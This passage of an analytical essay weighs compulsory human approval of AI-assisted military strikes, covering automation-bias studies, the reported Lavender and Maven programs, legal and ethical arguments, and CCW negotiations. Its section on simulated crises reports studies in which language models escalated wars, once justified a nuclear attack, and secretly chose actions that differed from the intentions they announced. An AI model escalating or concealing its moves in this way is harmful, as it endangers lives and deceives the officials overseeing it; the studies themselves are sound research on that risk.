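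Evidence on language models as advisers also comes mostly from medicine. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised trial in which doctors showed automation bias, deferring to an advanced language model in their diagnoses even when it was wrong. People might trust fluent prose more than a bare score, but the clinical review found no study that tested this directly.

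People seem warier when the advice is moral. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advice on ethical military decisions, participants often questioned whether a computer could understand right and wrong, and none who had a robot adviser wrote that they followed it blindly. But people's written reasons are weak evidence of what influenced them. The finding also offers limited reassurance about targeting, because targeting software rarely addresses whether killing is justified. It identifies a building as a weapons store, and once an officer accepts that, the moral question may seem settled.

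### From the laboratory to combat

The percentages from these experiments should not be used in the formula as a real targeting cell's error rate. Advice in the aircraft and robot tasks was wrong about half the time, and an army would be unlikely to buy software that bad. But better software may make reviewers less careful, since few people will closely study a proposal after 200 good ones in a row. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier research which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied.

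Both experiments also asked people for their own answer before showing them the advice, whereas a targeting officer usually starts from the machine's proposal and may never form a separate opinion. The experiments could therefore understate the problem.

A laboratory also cannot reproduce weeks of broken sleep, a commander demanding more targets, or the death of a friend. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition*, a study of undersea threat detection, offers limited evidence about tiredness. It found that automatic cues did not help participants find more threats when they were alert, but that detection with cues held up as they tired. However, tired participants were more confident in their false alarms, which is a problem in someone deciding whether to fire.

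Other differences between the experiments and war favour real armies. Several analysts and a lawyer may review a planned strike over days, using intelligence from unrelated sources, and they know that the deaths will be real. The aircraft and robot experiments tested individuals on a task they had only just learned. The results show that a sign-off can fail even when the person is trying to get the answer right, but how often it fails in war depends on how an army organises the work.

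### Iraq, Gaza and Iran

In 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. Horowitz and Kahn attribute both accidents partly to failures in the systems that track aircraft and tell friend from foe. They describe a chain of human and machine errors that began with a mistake by an automated aid and grew worse because of an established practice of leaving the automated settings on.

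People often cite these accidents as examples of automation bias, and the habit of relying on the automatic settings is consistent with that. But overcoming the bias alone would not have saved those crews, because even a sceptical operator may have no better information if the identification equipment fails, and an operator who believes that a missile is approaching has very little time to look for it.

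In Gaza, by contrast, the alleged lack of checking was official policy. +972 Magazine's *'Lavender'* (2024), an investigation with the Israeli outlet Local Call, draws on accounts from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They described a program, Lavender, that rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant, and at its peak marked 37,000 people. About two weeks into the war, the army reportedly let officers adopt the program's results without examining the underlying intelligence, after staff had checked a sample of several hundred and found 90% correct.

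One senior officer, B., spent about 20 seconds on each target, checking only that it was a man. At that rate, one person could clear all 37,000 names in 26 eight-hour shifts. The check would catch a woman marked by mistake but miss most of the errors the officers listed, such as a policeman, a man with the same name as a militant, or someone using a militant's old phone. B. said that when targets ran short, superiors demanded more and the army attacked people with lower ratings, which is the change of threshold in the worked example. B. also defended the method, trusting statistics more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days before.

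The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) denies most of this. It told the Guardian in a statement that it uses no AI system to identify terrorists, and that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack. Its directives require analysts to examine each target independently. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), which compares the two accounts, notes that the IDF does not appear to deny using digital tools to produce targets on a large scale.

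The accounts are partly compatible, since officers under pressure can skip a check that a directive requires. But Meyer (2024), in *Israel's reported use of AI in its Gaza war*, says that Fortune could not verify the officers' claims, and RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* argues that no one can fully judge them without access to the army's systems. Kahn and colleagues, citing a later Washington Post investigation, think the reports that reviewers had only seconds were probably wrong. They interpret Lavender's use as reflecting the level of confidence that commanders were willing to accept.

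If the officers are right, "automation bias" is a misleading name for what happened, because B. knew that about one target in ten was wrong. The army had decided that this error rate was acceptable and that checking was not worth the time. Training reviewers would not fix that. If Kahn and colleagues are right, the important human decision was still the choice of threshold.

The scale of AI use in the Iran war is well established. The US military has confirmed using "a variety of advanced AI tools" to sift data in seconds, according to Common Dreams' *Question for Hegseth* (2026). O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that American and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help. Hudson's *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) says that Maven supported almost all of the American strikes. Kahn and colleagues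 add that the system brought information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days.

It is much less clear how people reviewed those targets. Former officials told O'Connor that the software largely worked as programmed and that the people behind it may have been unable to keep up. That is a plausible judgment from experienced people, but not a measurement. "Supported" is also vague, since it could mean that Maven proposed a target or only displayed it on a map.

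In the worst known case, a strike on a school in Minab on 28 February, the first day of the war, reportedly killed more than 120 children. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* says the US military has not officially acknowledged responsibility, though Central Command, which runs the American campaign, has since tightened its targeting procedures. Jagran's Hindi-language newspaper report *ईरान-अमेरिका युद्ध* says an investigation blamed outdated information and excessive reliance on AI.

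Outdated data and inadequate review are separate failures, and the public evidence does not show how much each contributed to the strike on the school in Minab. If an old database listed the school as a military building, a careful officer using the same database would have approved the strike too, with or without AI. If newer images showed a playground and no one looked at them, the review failed. It is too early to say whether automation bias was a cause.

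Shabibi reports in *Maven's dawn* (2026) that civilian harm in Somalia rose after the US military introduced Maven. The Trump administration had also loosened the rules for strikes there in 2017, so the rise does not show that the software caused the harm.

### Making the review stronger

The simplest remedy is a minimum review time, which need not require many staff. At the Iran campaign's average of about 340 targets a day, spending ten minutes on each would take 57 hours of work a day, or just over seven people working eight-hour shifts. Even the first day's 1,000 targets would need only 21 such shifts. A proper check may take a team several hours, which would require many more people, but armies plan many strikes well in advance. A minimum time would not work for a Patriot crew, who may have only seconds. Reviewers can also defeat it by approving a target at once and waiting for the time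 to pass. The ten minutes help only if reviewers have something to examine, such as recent footage or the original intelligence.

A daily cap on proposed targets protects the time reviewers have for each one and limits the damage if they review poorly. If 7 in every 100 proposals are wrong and reviewers catch none of them, an army that reviews 50 a day will approve 3 or 4 wrong targets, compared with 70 if it reviews 1,000. But some genuine targets will survive because of the cap, perhaps including a launcher that later kills someone, and commanders will press to raise the cap when the war goes badly. The cap also needs a definition of a target, or staff will enter a whole street as one.

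Adding a second reviewer helps if the two make different mistakes. In the example, suppose a second person also rejects 30% of the wrong targets that reach her and 5% of the right ones. Then 4.9 of the 86.1 remaining targets are wrong, or 5.7% instead of 7.6%. If she looks at the same screen and sees her colleague's approval, she will probably miss what he missed, and the share of wrong targets will barely fall. She should work from different evidence and not know his answer. Central Command's response to Minab included more use of AI to verify intelligence, but a second program that reads the same outdated file will repeat the mistake.

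Software could also show how uncertain it is. The cadets seem to have used information about reliability, since they switched in 8.5% of rounds when the experimenters described the adviser as well tested and in 4.6% when it was still in testing. Young people in the public sample made almost no distinction. But a score can also bias what people see. The experiment in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* gave candidate faces random confidence scores to test whether a high score would make an innocent face look more like the culprit's. A score can also be used to set a cut-off for attack, as reportedly happened with Lavender, which scored everyone. Showing a reviewer where the information came from and how old it is may be more useful, since she can act on that by asking for a new photograph.

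The evidence for training comes mainly from the cadets. The radiologists show its limits, because even the most experienced were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The evidence on simple warnings is mixed. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* found that warnings reduced the bias people picked up from a faulty system in a tissue-classification task. Yet Holbrook's robot warned every participant that it could be wrong, and most still deferred to it. A specific warning ("this program confuses ambulances with troop carriers") would probably work better than a general one, though neither study tested this.

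Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people deliberate before they see the AI's recommendation, or showing it only on request. They cite an experiment on planning healthy meals in which similar measures reduced excessive trust. But their own participants had already given an answer before the robot spoke. Committing to an answer is evidently not enough if a person has little evidence for it. The reviewer would therefore need to see the raw intelligence before the software's verdict, which would slow each review.

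Planted false targets would let an army measure the rejection rate, which the other remedies cannot do. Airport security already uses this method, with software that adds images of fictional weapons to X-rays of real bags. A targeting cell could mix known civilian sites into the queue and count how many the reviewers reject. It would need a fair number of them, because 6 rejections out of 20 would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 15% to 52%, while 60 out of 200 would narrow the range to between 24% and 37%. The fakes must resemble the software's real mistakes, or reviewers will learn to spot them and the measured rate will be too high. The tests would also take up reviewers' time, and the system would need a dependable way to keep approved fakes from ever reaching a pilot. An army that ran such tests could at least find out whether its reviewers catch 80% of wrong targets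 or only 10%, and slow down if the rate was that low.

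## Arguments for and against compulsory authorisation

Evidence about how well people review targets doesn't settle whether human authorisation should be compulsory. A reviewer who catches only one wrong target in ten might still be worth having if the law requires a human decision, or if someone must be held responsible for the deaths. Supporters of compulsory authorisation base their case on law, responsibility, dignity and the risk of accidental war. Opponents argue mainly that waiting for permission puts an army at a disadvantage in combat.

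### The argument from law

International humanitarian law requires attackers to make judgments that no formula can settle, such as whether the expected civilian harm would be "excessive". In *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, the philosopher Peter Asaro (2012) argues for a ban partly on the grounds that distinction, proportionality and military necessity all implicitly require human judgment.

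The law professor Eric Talbot Jensen (2020), in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, replies that the rules require an analysis but do not specify who or what must perform it. He would want a machine to perform the analysis if it could do so better. Paul Ney, then the Pentagon's top lawyer, made a similar argument in 2019, calling human control a useful means of applying the law but not an end in itself.

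A machine may not be able to do the analysis. Jensen quotes the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who points out that a learning system needs precisely labelled examples, but words like "excessive" may be deliberately vague to leave room for context and expert judgment. Engineers could train a system on commanders' past decisions, but commanders disagree, and some of those decisions were presumably unlawful. Jensen acknowledges such limits but does not consider them a legal bar.

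The argument also relies on the law addressing people. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I places its duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", which is hard to read as including a program. Masahiro Kurosaki, whom Jensen also cites, calls the human-centred approach a product of history that could change. He may be right, but that would be a reason to amend the treaty rather than to reinterpret its current text.

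Even so, Article 57 can apply to someone other than the person who picks the target. When states negotiated the article, Switzerland complained that its wording might burden junior officers with decisions that belonged to their superiors. Most delegations nevertheless wanted a single provision to cover everyone from the high command to a lieutenant in close combat. Jensen concludes that the article covers those who order autonomous weapons into battle. A general who sends out such a weapon on Monday has therefore "decided upon" an attack that it carries out on Tuesday.

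The argument for compulsory authorisation is weakest in its last step, from "a person must judge the attack" to "a person must approve each target". No treaty says that a person must approve each target, and governments disagree. Greece and Germany hold that the law requires some human control over selecting and engaging targets, while Britain has said that direct human involvement in every detailed action may be neither practical nor desirable. The law does seem to require the person launching the weapon to know enough to judge what it will do. In a town, that duty comes close to requiring approval of each target.

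### The argument from responsibility

The philosopher Robert Sparrow gave the best-known version of this argument in *Killer Robots* (2007). He holds that a war can be just only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it. He argues that the programmers could not predict what a learning system would do, the officer who sent it out did not choose the target, and the machine cannot suffer punishment in any meaningful sense. Sparrow concludes that if none of them can fairly be blamed, armies should not use the weapon.

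The starting point can be questioned, since war already causes deaths for which nobody is to blame. A shell with a faulty fuse may hit a house even though the factory and the gun crew did everything properly. Sparrow's defenders can answer that the fuse made no decision. Ardania's drone classified a truck as a missile launcher, a judgment that a person would have made, and had to account for, in any earlier war.

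Sparrow's treatment of the officer is more doubtful. Stop Killer Robots' *Autonomous weapons and digital dehumanization* (2023) stresses that whoever activates such a weapon does not know exactly whom it will strike, where or when. But an officer who knows this and still launches the weapon into a crowded town is reckless, and we blame people for recklessness.

Lawyers often turn to command responsibility, which makes a commander criminally liable for failing to prevent or punish crimes that he knew, or should have known, his subordinates were committing. The doctrine fits AI weapons badly because it requires a subordinate who committed a crime, and a program has no criminal intent. Charging the commander directly with an indiscriminate attack is more promising. But that charge would also fail if the weapon had passed every test and then malfunctioned in a way no one foresaw.

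A state already owes compensation when its armed forces break the law (whether a machine's act counts as the state's is a question of attribution). In *War Torts* (2016), the law professor Rebecca Crootof argues that an autonomous weapon could seriously violate international humanitarian law without anyone acting intentionally or recklessly, in which case there would be no war crime to prosecute. She proposes holding states liable for such "war torts", much as the owner of a dangerous factory may have to pay for an explosion even after taking every care.

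Compensation doesn't satisfy people who want a culprit, and victims would struggle to collect it. Barakat, who lost an arm in the 2019 strike in Syria, could not get the US military to accept that it had harmed him. But liability without fault would give governments a financial reason to test weapons properly, which punishing an officer who was merely unlucky would not.

Compulsory approval can also misplace blame. If a commander approves strikes on 200 buildings at 18 seconds each and one turns out to be a clinic, the commander is the obvious person to blame, although the fault may lie with whoever set the pace. To spread responsibility more fairly, Khachatryan, in *Military AI Challenges Human Accountability*, proposes a record linking every stage of a system's life, from data collection to the review after a strike, to identifiable people or teams. The system's logs would store these links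 so that investigators could trace a fault years later. This record would be useful whether or not someone approved each strike, so the need to assign responsibility is not by itself a conclusive reason to require approval.

### The argument from dignity

Supporters of this argument think the way a person is killed can wrong them even if the killing is otherwise lawful. A sceptic may say that it makes no difference to the dead whether a human or a computer chose them, but how a decision is reached can matter to the person it affects. Most people would object to a court that decided guilt by tossing a coin, even when the coin gave the right verdict.

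Human Rights Watch objects that machines cannot understand the value of a life and would reduce people to data points. The ICRC's blog post *Autonomous weapon systems a threat to human dignity* (2018) quotes a stronger statement from Christof Heyns, a former UN investigator of unlawful killings, who called the use of force by unmanned systems an "affront to human dignity". But Heyns was writing about law enforcement, where police may normally kill only to protect life. In war, a soldier may lawfully kill an enemy soldier who is asleep, so Heyns's claim applies only partly there.

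One objection to the dignity argument is that shells and mines don't understand the value of a life either. There is a good reply about shells, because a gunner decides where to aim them, whereas in an autonomous weapon, as Heyns (2017) notes, a computer makes that decision. Mines are harder to distinguish from autonomous weapons, because a mine is set off by the weight of whoever steps on it and understands even less than a drone. Anyone who accepts the dignity argument should probably condemn mines too. Most states have banned anti-personnel mines, but chiefly because they go on maiming civilians for decades after a war. Sharkey (2018), in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity*, lists several scholars who criticise the reliance on dignity in this debate.

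*Crimes of Dispassion*, a paper on the ethics of systematic killing, argues that autonomous weapons dehumanise both the people they strike and the people who use them, and that official authorisation and routine further erode moral restraint. If that is right, human authorisation could also weaken restraint. An officer who approves the names of targets all day is doing routine, officially sanctioned work, and may give no thought to each life.

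The dignity argument, then, is a case for someone paying real attention to the person about to die, and a signature matters only as a sign of that attention. Supporters of the argument rarely mention that it gives no reason to require approval for shooting down a missile, which has no one aboard to wrong.

### The argument from escalation

This argument concerns unintended wars. In a crisis, governments may send uncrewed weapons forward because doing so risks none of their own soldiers. If one of these weapons fires when its operator did not want it to, the other side sees an attack and cannot tell that it was a mistake. If the other side's weapons respond automatically, the exchange of fire may be well under way before a minister can respond.

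*Autonomous Weapon Systems, International Crises, and Anticipatory Self-Defense* (Leys, 2020) acknowledges these dangers but argues that, with the right rules, such weapons could make unintended escalation less likely. A frightened crew may shoot first, whereas a drone with no crew can wait, because if the enemy shoots it down, nobody dies and the government can still decide to do nothing. This is a reasonable objection to the idea that autonomy always raises the risk. But it depends on armies programming their drones to wait, and an army worried about losing expensive equipment might not.

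Leys opens with a case in which one man's refusal may have prevented a nuclear war. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, American warships dropped practice depth charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface. Its crew had been out of contact with Moscow for two days, the temperature aboard had reached 45°C, and the officers believed that the Americans were trying to kill them. They had nuclear torpedoes and prior authority to use them. The second-in-command, Vasili Arkhipov, withheld his consent, which was enough to stop the launch under Soviet procedure. That procedure mattered as much as the human judgment that often gets the credit, since others aboard were frightened enough to consider firing.

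### Simulated crises played by language models

Real cases like this are rare, so researchers have put language models in charge of imaginary countries. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had eight copies of the same model play eight nations for 14 simulated days. Each day, every nation chose from 27 actions, from peace talks to a nuclear attack, and another model summarised the consequences. The researchers scored each action from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear use, and ran every combination of five models and three opening scenarios ten times.

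All five models escalated at first, and none showed a statistically significant de-escalation over the 14 days. Even in the scenario that began without a conflict, GPT-3.5's average escalation score rose from about 10 to 26. Most of the models rarely launched nuclear attacks, which made up 0.21% of GPT-3.5's actions in that scenario and none of GPT-4's or Claude 2's. The figure was 7% for a version of GPT-4 without the usual training on human feedback, and that model once justified a nuclear attack with the words "We have it! Let's use it."

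*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes 21 games between two fictional nuclear powers, in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played against one another and against copies of themselves. These models are now obsolete, but the worry about military AI remains. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at once, so neither could see the other's move before choosing its own.

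In 95% of the games, at least one side reached or passed the level of tactical nuclear use. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession in 329 turns. When one side took a nuclear-level step, its opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time. Deadlines had a large effect on the results. In open-ended games, GPT-5.2 seldom crossed the tactical threshold and lost all four games against other models. In games with a deadline, it crossed the threshold every time and won six of eight.

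The game's rules explain part of this. On each turn, the side that had acted more aggressively gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a large enough territorial lead won the game. Lives did not count towards victory, so a model that conceded was playing badly. The 95% figure also covers everything above the first tactical strike on Payne's ladder, including some steps that were only threats.

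Accidents also pushed the results toward escalation. At nuclear levels, each action had a 5–15% chance of becoming one to three steps more severe, and never less. The LessWrong post *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* points out that this rule caused two of the three all-out nuclear wars. Payne reports that GPT-5.2 had chosen a less severe action in both, while Gemini started the third war deliberately.

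Models showed much more restraint in a study without territory or points. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Benjamin Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on multiple-choice questions about 76 escalation scenarios, five times for each version. Every model chose to use nuclear weapons in under 2% of its answers and to threaten their use in 8% to 22%. Because GPT-5.2 was in both studies, the difference suggests that the structure of Payne's game explains much of its behaviour there.

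The benchmark also showed that the models' advice was inconsistent, which is perhaps a more practical concern. All five answers to an identical question agreed in only 43% of cases, and in 24% a model picked a nuclear option on some tries and a non-nuclear one on others. A minister who asked only once would not know that asking again might produce the opposite advice. The models also chose nuclear options in 31% of answers when advising North Korea but in 10% when advising the United States, though some of that gap may reflect real differences in doctrine.

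Instructions can make a language model less aggressive. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, partly repeated the experiment by Rivera and colleagues with one small model, Mistral-7B. Telling the model to think privately about de-escalation before acting cut its average escalation score by 57%, and making its output less random cut the score by up to 48%. They conclude that calls to restrict such models are premature. But tension still rose over the 14-day simulation, and a government could just as easily instruct its model to be tough.

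In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) caution against inferring much about real wars from these games, which they argue yield data on language models and not on human leaders. They find the escalation unsurprising because the models learned from strategic writing that dwells on threats and from official statements that exaggerate states' willingness to use nuclear weapons. An earlier paper, *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024), supports their caution. It found that models and human players agreed on only about half of the 21 possible actions in a US–China war game.

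The question of authorisation, though, depends on how the models behave, and they behave too erratically to be allowed to decide whether to start or widen a war. Payne notes that nobody proposes letting them make nuclear decisions. The experiments provide much less evidence about weapons. A drone looking for tanks doesn't reason about credibility, and none of these studies tested whether a person should approve each strike on a tank in a war already being fought.

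### The case against waiting for approval

Defence against missiles is the clearest case in which human approval takes too long. Suppose a ship's radar first detects a low-flying missile 25 kilometres away. The missile arrives in 83 seconds if it travels at 300 metres a second, and in 28 seconds at 900 metres a second. If 14 of the faster missiles arrived together, an officer who had to approve each interception would have two seconds per missile, even if aiming took no time. Navies therefore use automatic guns such as Phalanx, and armies use its land-based version against rockets and mortar shells.

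Supporters of authorisation can accept this exception for defence without giving up much, because an officer can approve the whole defence by switching it on. The exception will occasionally lead to disasters like the Patriot batteries' destruction of two friendly aircraft in 2003. Attackers have a weaker claim to it because they usually choose when to begin and can plan time for a review. They have less choice when a mobile launcher will drive away in five minutes, but that is still enough time for a quick decision.

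If a drone may strike only with approval at the last moment, an enemy can also defeat it by jamming its radio, which is cheaper than shooting it down. An army that obeyed such a rule would lose most of its drones' value where the fighting was hardest. The remedy is to allow approval earlier, so that a drone that loses its link can still finish the attack on the vehicle a person chose. Some missions would still fail. That is tolerable for an attack, where the loss is usually one target, but a ship's defensive guns should be able to keep firing even if an enemy jams the bridge.

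The objection based on accuracy is morally more serious. Ney argued that autonomy makes weapons more precise, in which case requiring human decisions might cause civilian deaths that autonomy would have prevented. Jensen claims more cautiously that machines may in future apply the law as well as people or better. Neither man offers figures from combat.

Even if autonomous weapons make fewer targeting mistakes than people, that mostly supports using them, not removing human approval. Suppose a weapon would attack 100 targets, three of them wrongly. A reviewer who can only veto strikes cannot add a fourth wrong target. If she catches one of the three, two remain, though she may also reject some correct targets by mistake. The crew of the Vincennes did worse than their computer because they could fire despite its identification of the target, which they could not have done with only a veto.

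Review can still lead to civilian deaths, because civilians may reach the target while the strike waits for approval. The solution is to let the weapon call off an attack by itself but not choose a new target. An army might also respond to a burdensome rule by going back to unguided shells, which would be worse for everyone near the target, so there is good reason to keep the procedure workable.

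Finally, an enemy may ignore the rule. If Belmark's drones fire at once while Ardania's wait for a major's approval, Belmark has an advantage, though its size varies greatly. A delay of a few minutes makes no difference to a planned strike on a bridge but may decide a fight between two drones. A state cannot drop its duties to civilians because its enemy has broken them, but it might well drop a mere policy of seeking approval once people started dying because of it. The temptation would be stronger if the state could cheat in secret. A rule is more likely to survive a war if it requires approval only where waiting does little harm.

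### A narrower rule

Khachatryan sketches a graded system along these lines. Defensive systems could act on prior authorisation within tight limits of place and time, urgent operations would need quick but explicit approval, and strikes with grave consequences would always get a full review. The arguments above support something similar, with a few additions:

- A named person approves each attack likely to kill people. That person chooses the particular target, or group of targets, and has the time and evidence to refuse.
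- Weapons may act without further approval against incoming missiles, shells and uncrewed drones, within an area and period that an officer has set and while someone who can switch them off is watching.
- A weapon that loses its link may finish an attack only on the target that a person chose. It may always call an attack off.
- No program decides to start or widen a war, and none retaliates automatically. Senior leaders make those decisions.

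A compromise would require states to pay compensation for unlawful harm without first identifying a culprit, so that the person who approved a strike is not held responsible for every fault in the system. Supporters of compulsory authorisation would stop insisting that a person approve each interception, while opponents would give up weapons that search inhabited areas for people to attack, which are the hardest to reconcile with existing law.

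The two sides would still disagree about cases like the Ardanian major's order to attack any air-defence radar in a marked area. If she knows the area well enough, she has arguably made the judgments that the law requires, and she can answer for the result. But radars have crews, and she has not considered any crew individually. A government that accepts the dignity argument would require her to approve the attack on each radar, while one that doesn't accept it could reasonably let her order stand, but would have to write the exception into the rule.

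## Rules on human control of conventional weapons

No treaty obliges a government to require human approval of a strike. The best-known procedure for autonomous weapons is an internal Pentagon policy, which a defence secretary can rewrite. There are also voluntary declarations, non-binding principles that the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) have endorsed, and the terms on which companies sell AI to armed forces.

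### The Pentagon's procedure

Directive 3000.09 applies when officials decide which weapons soldiers will get. It does not require soldiers to seek permission before each shot. A design must leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment" and work in realistic tests against an enemy who adapts. Trained operators must be able to understand the controls, see what state the weapon is in, and follow clear steps to switch it on and off.

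Unless it is exempt, an autonomous weapon must also pass two senior reviews. Before formal development starts, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve it. They examine the design, the test plans and a preliminary legal review. The second review takes place before troops receive the weapon. The under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research and engineering, and the three officials examine test results, training and a full legal review.

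The exemptions from the two senior reviews are broad. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, so a drone that loses its link and finishes an attack on a vehicle its operator chose would not need them. Supervised weapons that defend crewed ships and bases against sudden or massed attacks are also exempt, which would include a ship's automatic guns. So are supervised weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles, and systems that only jam or otherwise disable equipment without physical force. A loitering munition that hunts for radars would have to pass both reviews.

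The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior reviews, but not the legal review, in cases of urgent military need. This makes the procedure weakest in wartime, when militaries are most tempted to use untested weapons.

This is still more than most governments have published. But all the reviewers work for the same defence secretary, the Pentagon doesn't routinely publish their decisions, and the Directive does not cover the CIA. The Congressional Research Service's 2026 primer describes the January 2023 version. The Pentagon could loosen the Directive without a vote in Congress, but Congress requires it to tell the defence committees within 30 days of any change, and to report each year until 2029 on the autonomous weapons it approves and deploys.

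The reviewers may soon have much more work. On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would put the armed forces' scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 30 November in which the planners aim to nominate a commander by 7 January 2027 and begin operating by 1 October. A new combatant command requires legislation, but the planners wrote that if Congress does not pass it, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

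They describe the command's mission as building cheap uncrewed weapons quickly and "winning the cost exchange", which means making the enemy spend more than the United States does. This is compatible with the Directive, and many uncrewed weapons have a remote pilot, so they do not need senior review. Three busy officials can carefully examine a few designs a year. But if the new command produces dozens, each with frequent software updates, their review could become as cursory as a 20-second check of a target, and waivers could become routine.

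Some members of Congress would rather put a requirement in law. Senator Elissa Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act, introduced in March 2026, would forbid the Pentagon to use autonomous weapons to kill without human authorisation. It also covers nuclear launch and mass surveillance of Americans. If the bill became law, no defence secretary could undo it alone. But a commander who launched a self-targeting weapon could claim that the launch was the authorisation, so the law may change very little unless it states what a person must approve, even though it sounds stricter than the Directive.

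### Declarations and summits

Breaking Defense (2023) reported that the Political Declaration, which the United States presented at a summit in The Hague that February, offered other countries non-binding "best practices" based on Pentagon policy. American officials feared that a treaty would hold back useful, even life-saving technology in the countries that obeyed it, while missing the dangers of AI outside autonomous weapons. The second concern has some merit, because rules on autonomous weapons do not cover software like Maven, whereas the Political Declaration covers all military AI.

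Governments that endorse the Declaration promise to review weapons for legality, to have senior officials oversee high-consequence uses, to train staff to recognise automation bias, and to keep the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. More than 50 had endorsed it by the end of 2024, but Russia and China had not. The Declaration has no inspections and does not require anyone to approve a strike. Ardania could endorse it and still send out the drone that killed the road crew, as long as it had tested the drone and a senior official had reviewed the plans.

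The summit in The Hague was the first in the REAIM series on responsible AI in the military domain. About 60 states, including the United States and China, supported its general call to action. At Seoul in 2024, a similar number backed a more detailed "blueprint", but China did not. At A Coruña in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed a list of 20 principles, and the United States and China declined. None of these texts is binding, so even a government that prefers voluntary rules may reject the ones on offer.

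### How one state can stop a decision

The CCW, adopted in 1980, is a framework to which states add protocols on particular weapons. Each protocol binds only the states that join it. The CCW has 128 parties, including the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel. Campaigners often cite its 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, which banned a weapon before any army had used it. That protocol had 111 parties in May 2026, according to *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), an article on the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞.

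Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, calls the CCW's practice of deciding by consensus a de facto veto and notes that the parties last adopted a protocol in 2003. Even routine business can be limited to what no party will oppose. The annual meeting in November 2025 lasted 31 minutes because delegates skipped the general debate and went straight to approving the final report (Reaching Critical Will, *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*).

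The United States would have reason to block a protocol even though it could refuse to join, because a ban that most of its allies had accepted could still cause it trouble. Those allies might decline to buy American autonomous weapons, host them or fight alongside them. A text adopted by consensus would also be harder to dismiss as the work of states that don't make such weapons. The power to block a protocol is also the main attraction of the CCW for the military powers, since it lets them take part without the risk of being outvoted.

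### The elements of September 2026

In 2023 the parties asked the GGE to draw up "a set of elements of an instrument", wording that did not commit them to a treaty. The group met formally for 30 days over three years. On the last day, 4 September 2026, *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026) reported that the talks might still fail, but the group adopted its report by consensus.

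The elements keep the December draft's call for a responsible chain of command and for limits on targets, time and area. Under the elements, states should also guard against biased data and automation bias, and responsibility for using a weapon cannot pass to the machine.

The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting the following week, shows how much delegations had given up to reach the agreement. Austria said that a few delegations had brought "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed. France listed topics missing from the text, including legal reviews of modified weapons, limits on a system's ability to change its own mission, and the details of testing. The United States also wanted more work on when a modified weapon needs a new review. The two camps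 might agree on this practical question, which is important for weapons whose software changes every few weeks.

Delegates disagreed on whether the text bans anything. France found "clear prohibitions" in it. According to 日本時事新聞's summary of an ICRC working paper, the ICRC said that the group had failed to agree on the substance of prohibitions and had only confirmed general principles of existing law. Both descriptions can be accurate if the text rules out only weapons that international humanitarian law already forbids. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch judged that the report fell short of the progress made in the talks but was a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

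### Four mandates for the next step

The elements are not binding, as Panama reminded the preparatory meeting, so the parties had to decide at their review conference in November what to do with them. Support for negotiations had grown quickly. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reports that Brazil, speaking for 42 countries in September 2025, declared the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations. Within a year, more than 70 states had taken that position.

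On 29 October 2026 the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which deals with disarmament, adopted a resolution urging the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". The vote was 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against it, and China abstained.

The resolution that 163 governments voted for asked for "an instrument" without specifying that it should be binding, so the vote did not show that all of them wanted a treaty. The Stop Killer Robots campaign counts fewer supporters of a binding instrument. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) reports the campaign's count as 130 countries. The campaign's own *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives a tally of 98 halfway through the review conference, and according to Jurist this includes states that were only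 open to negotiating one. Supporters had a large majority on any of these counts, but the conference would not decide by majority vote.

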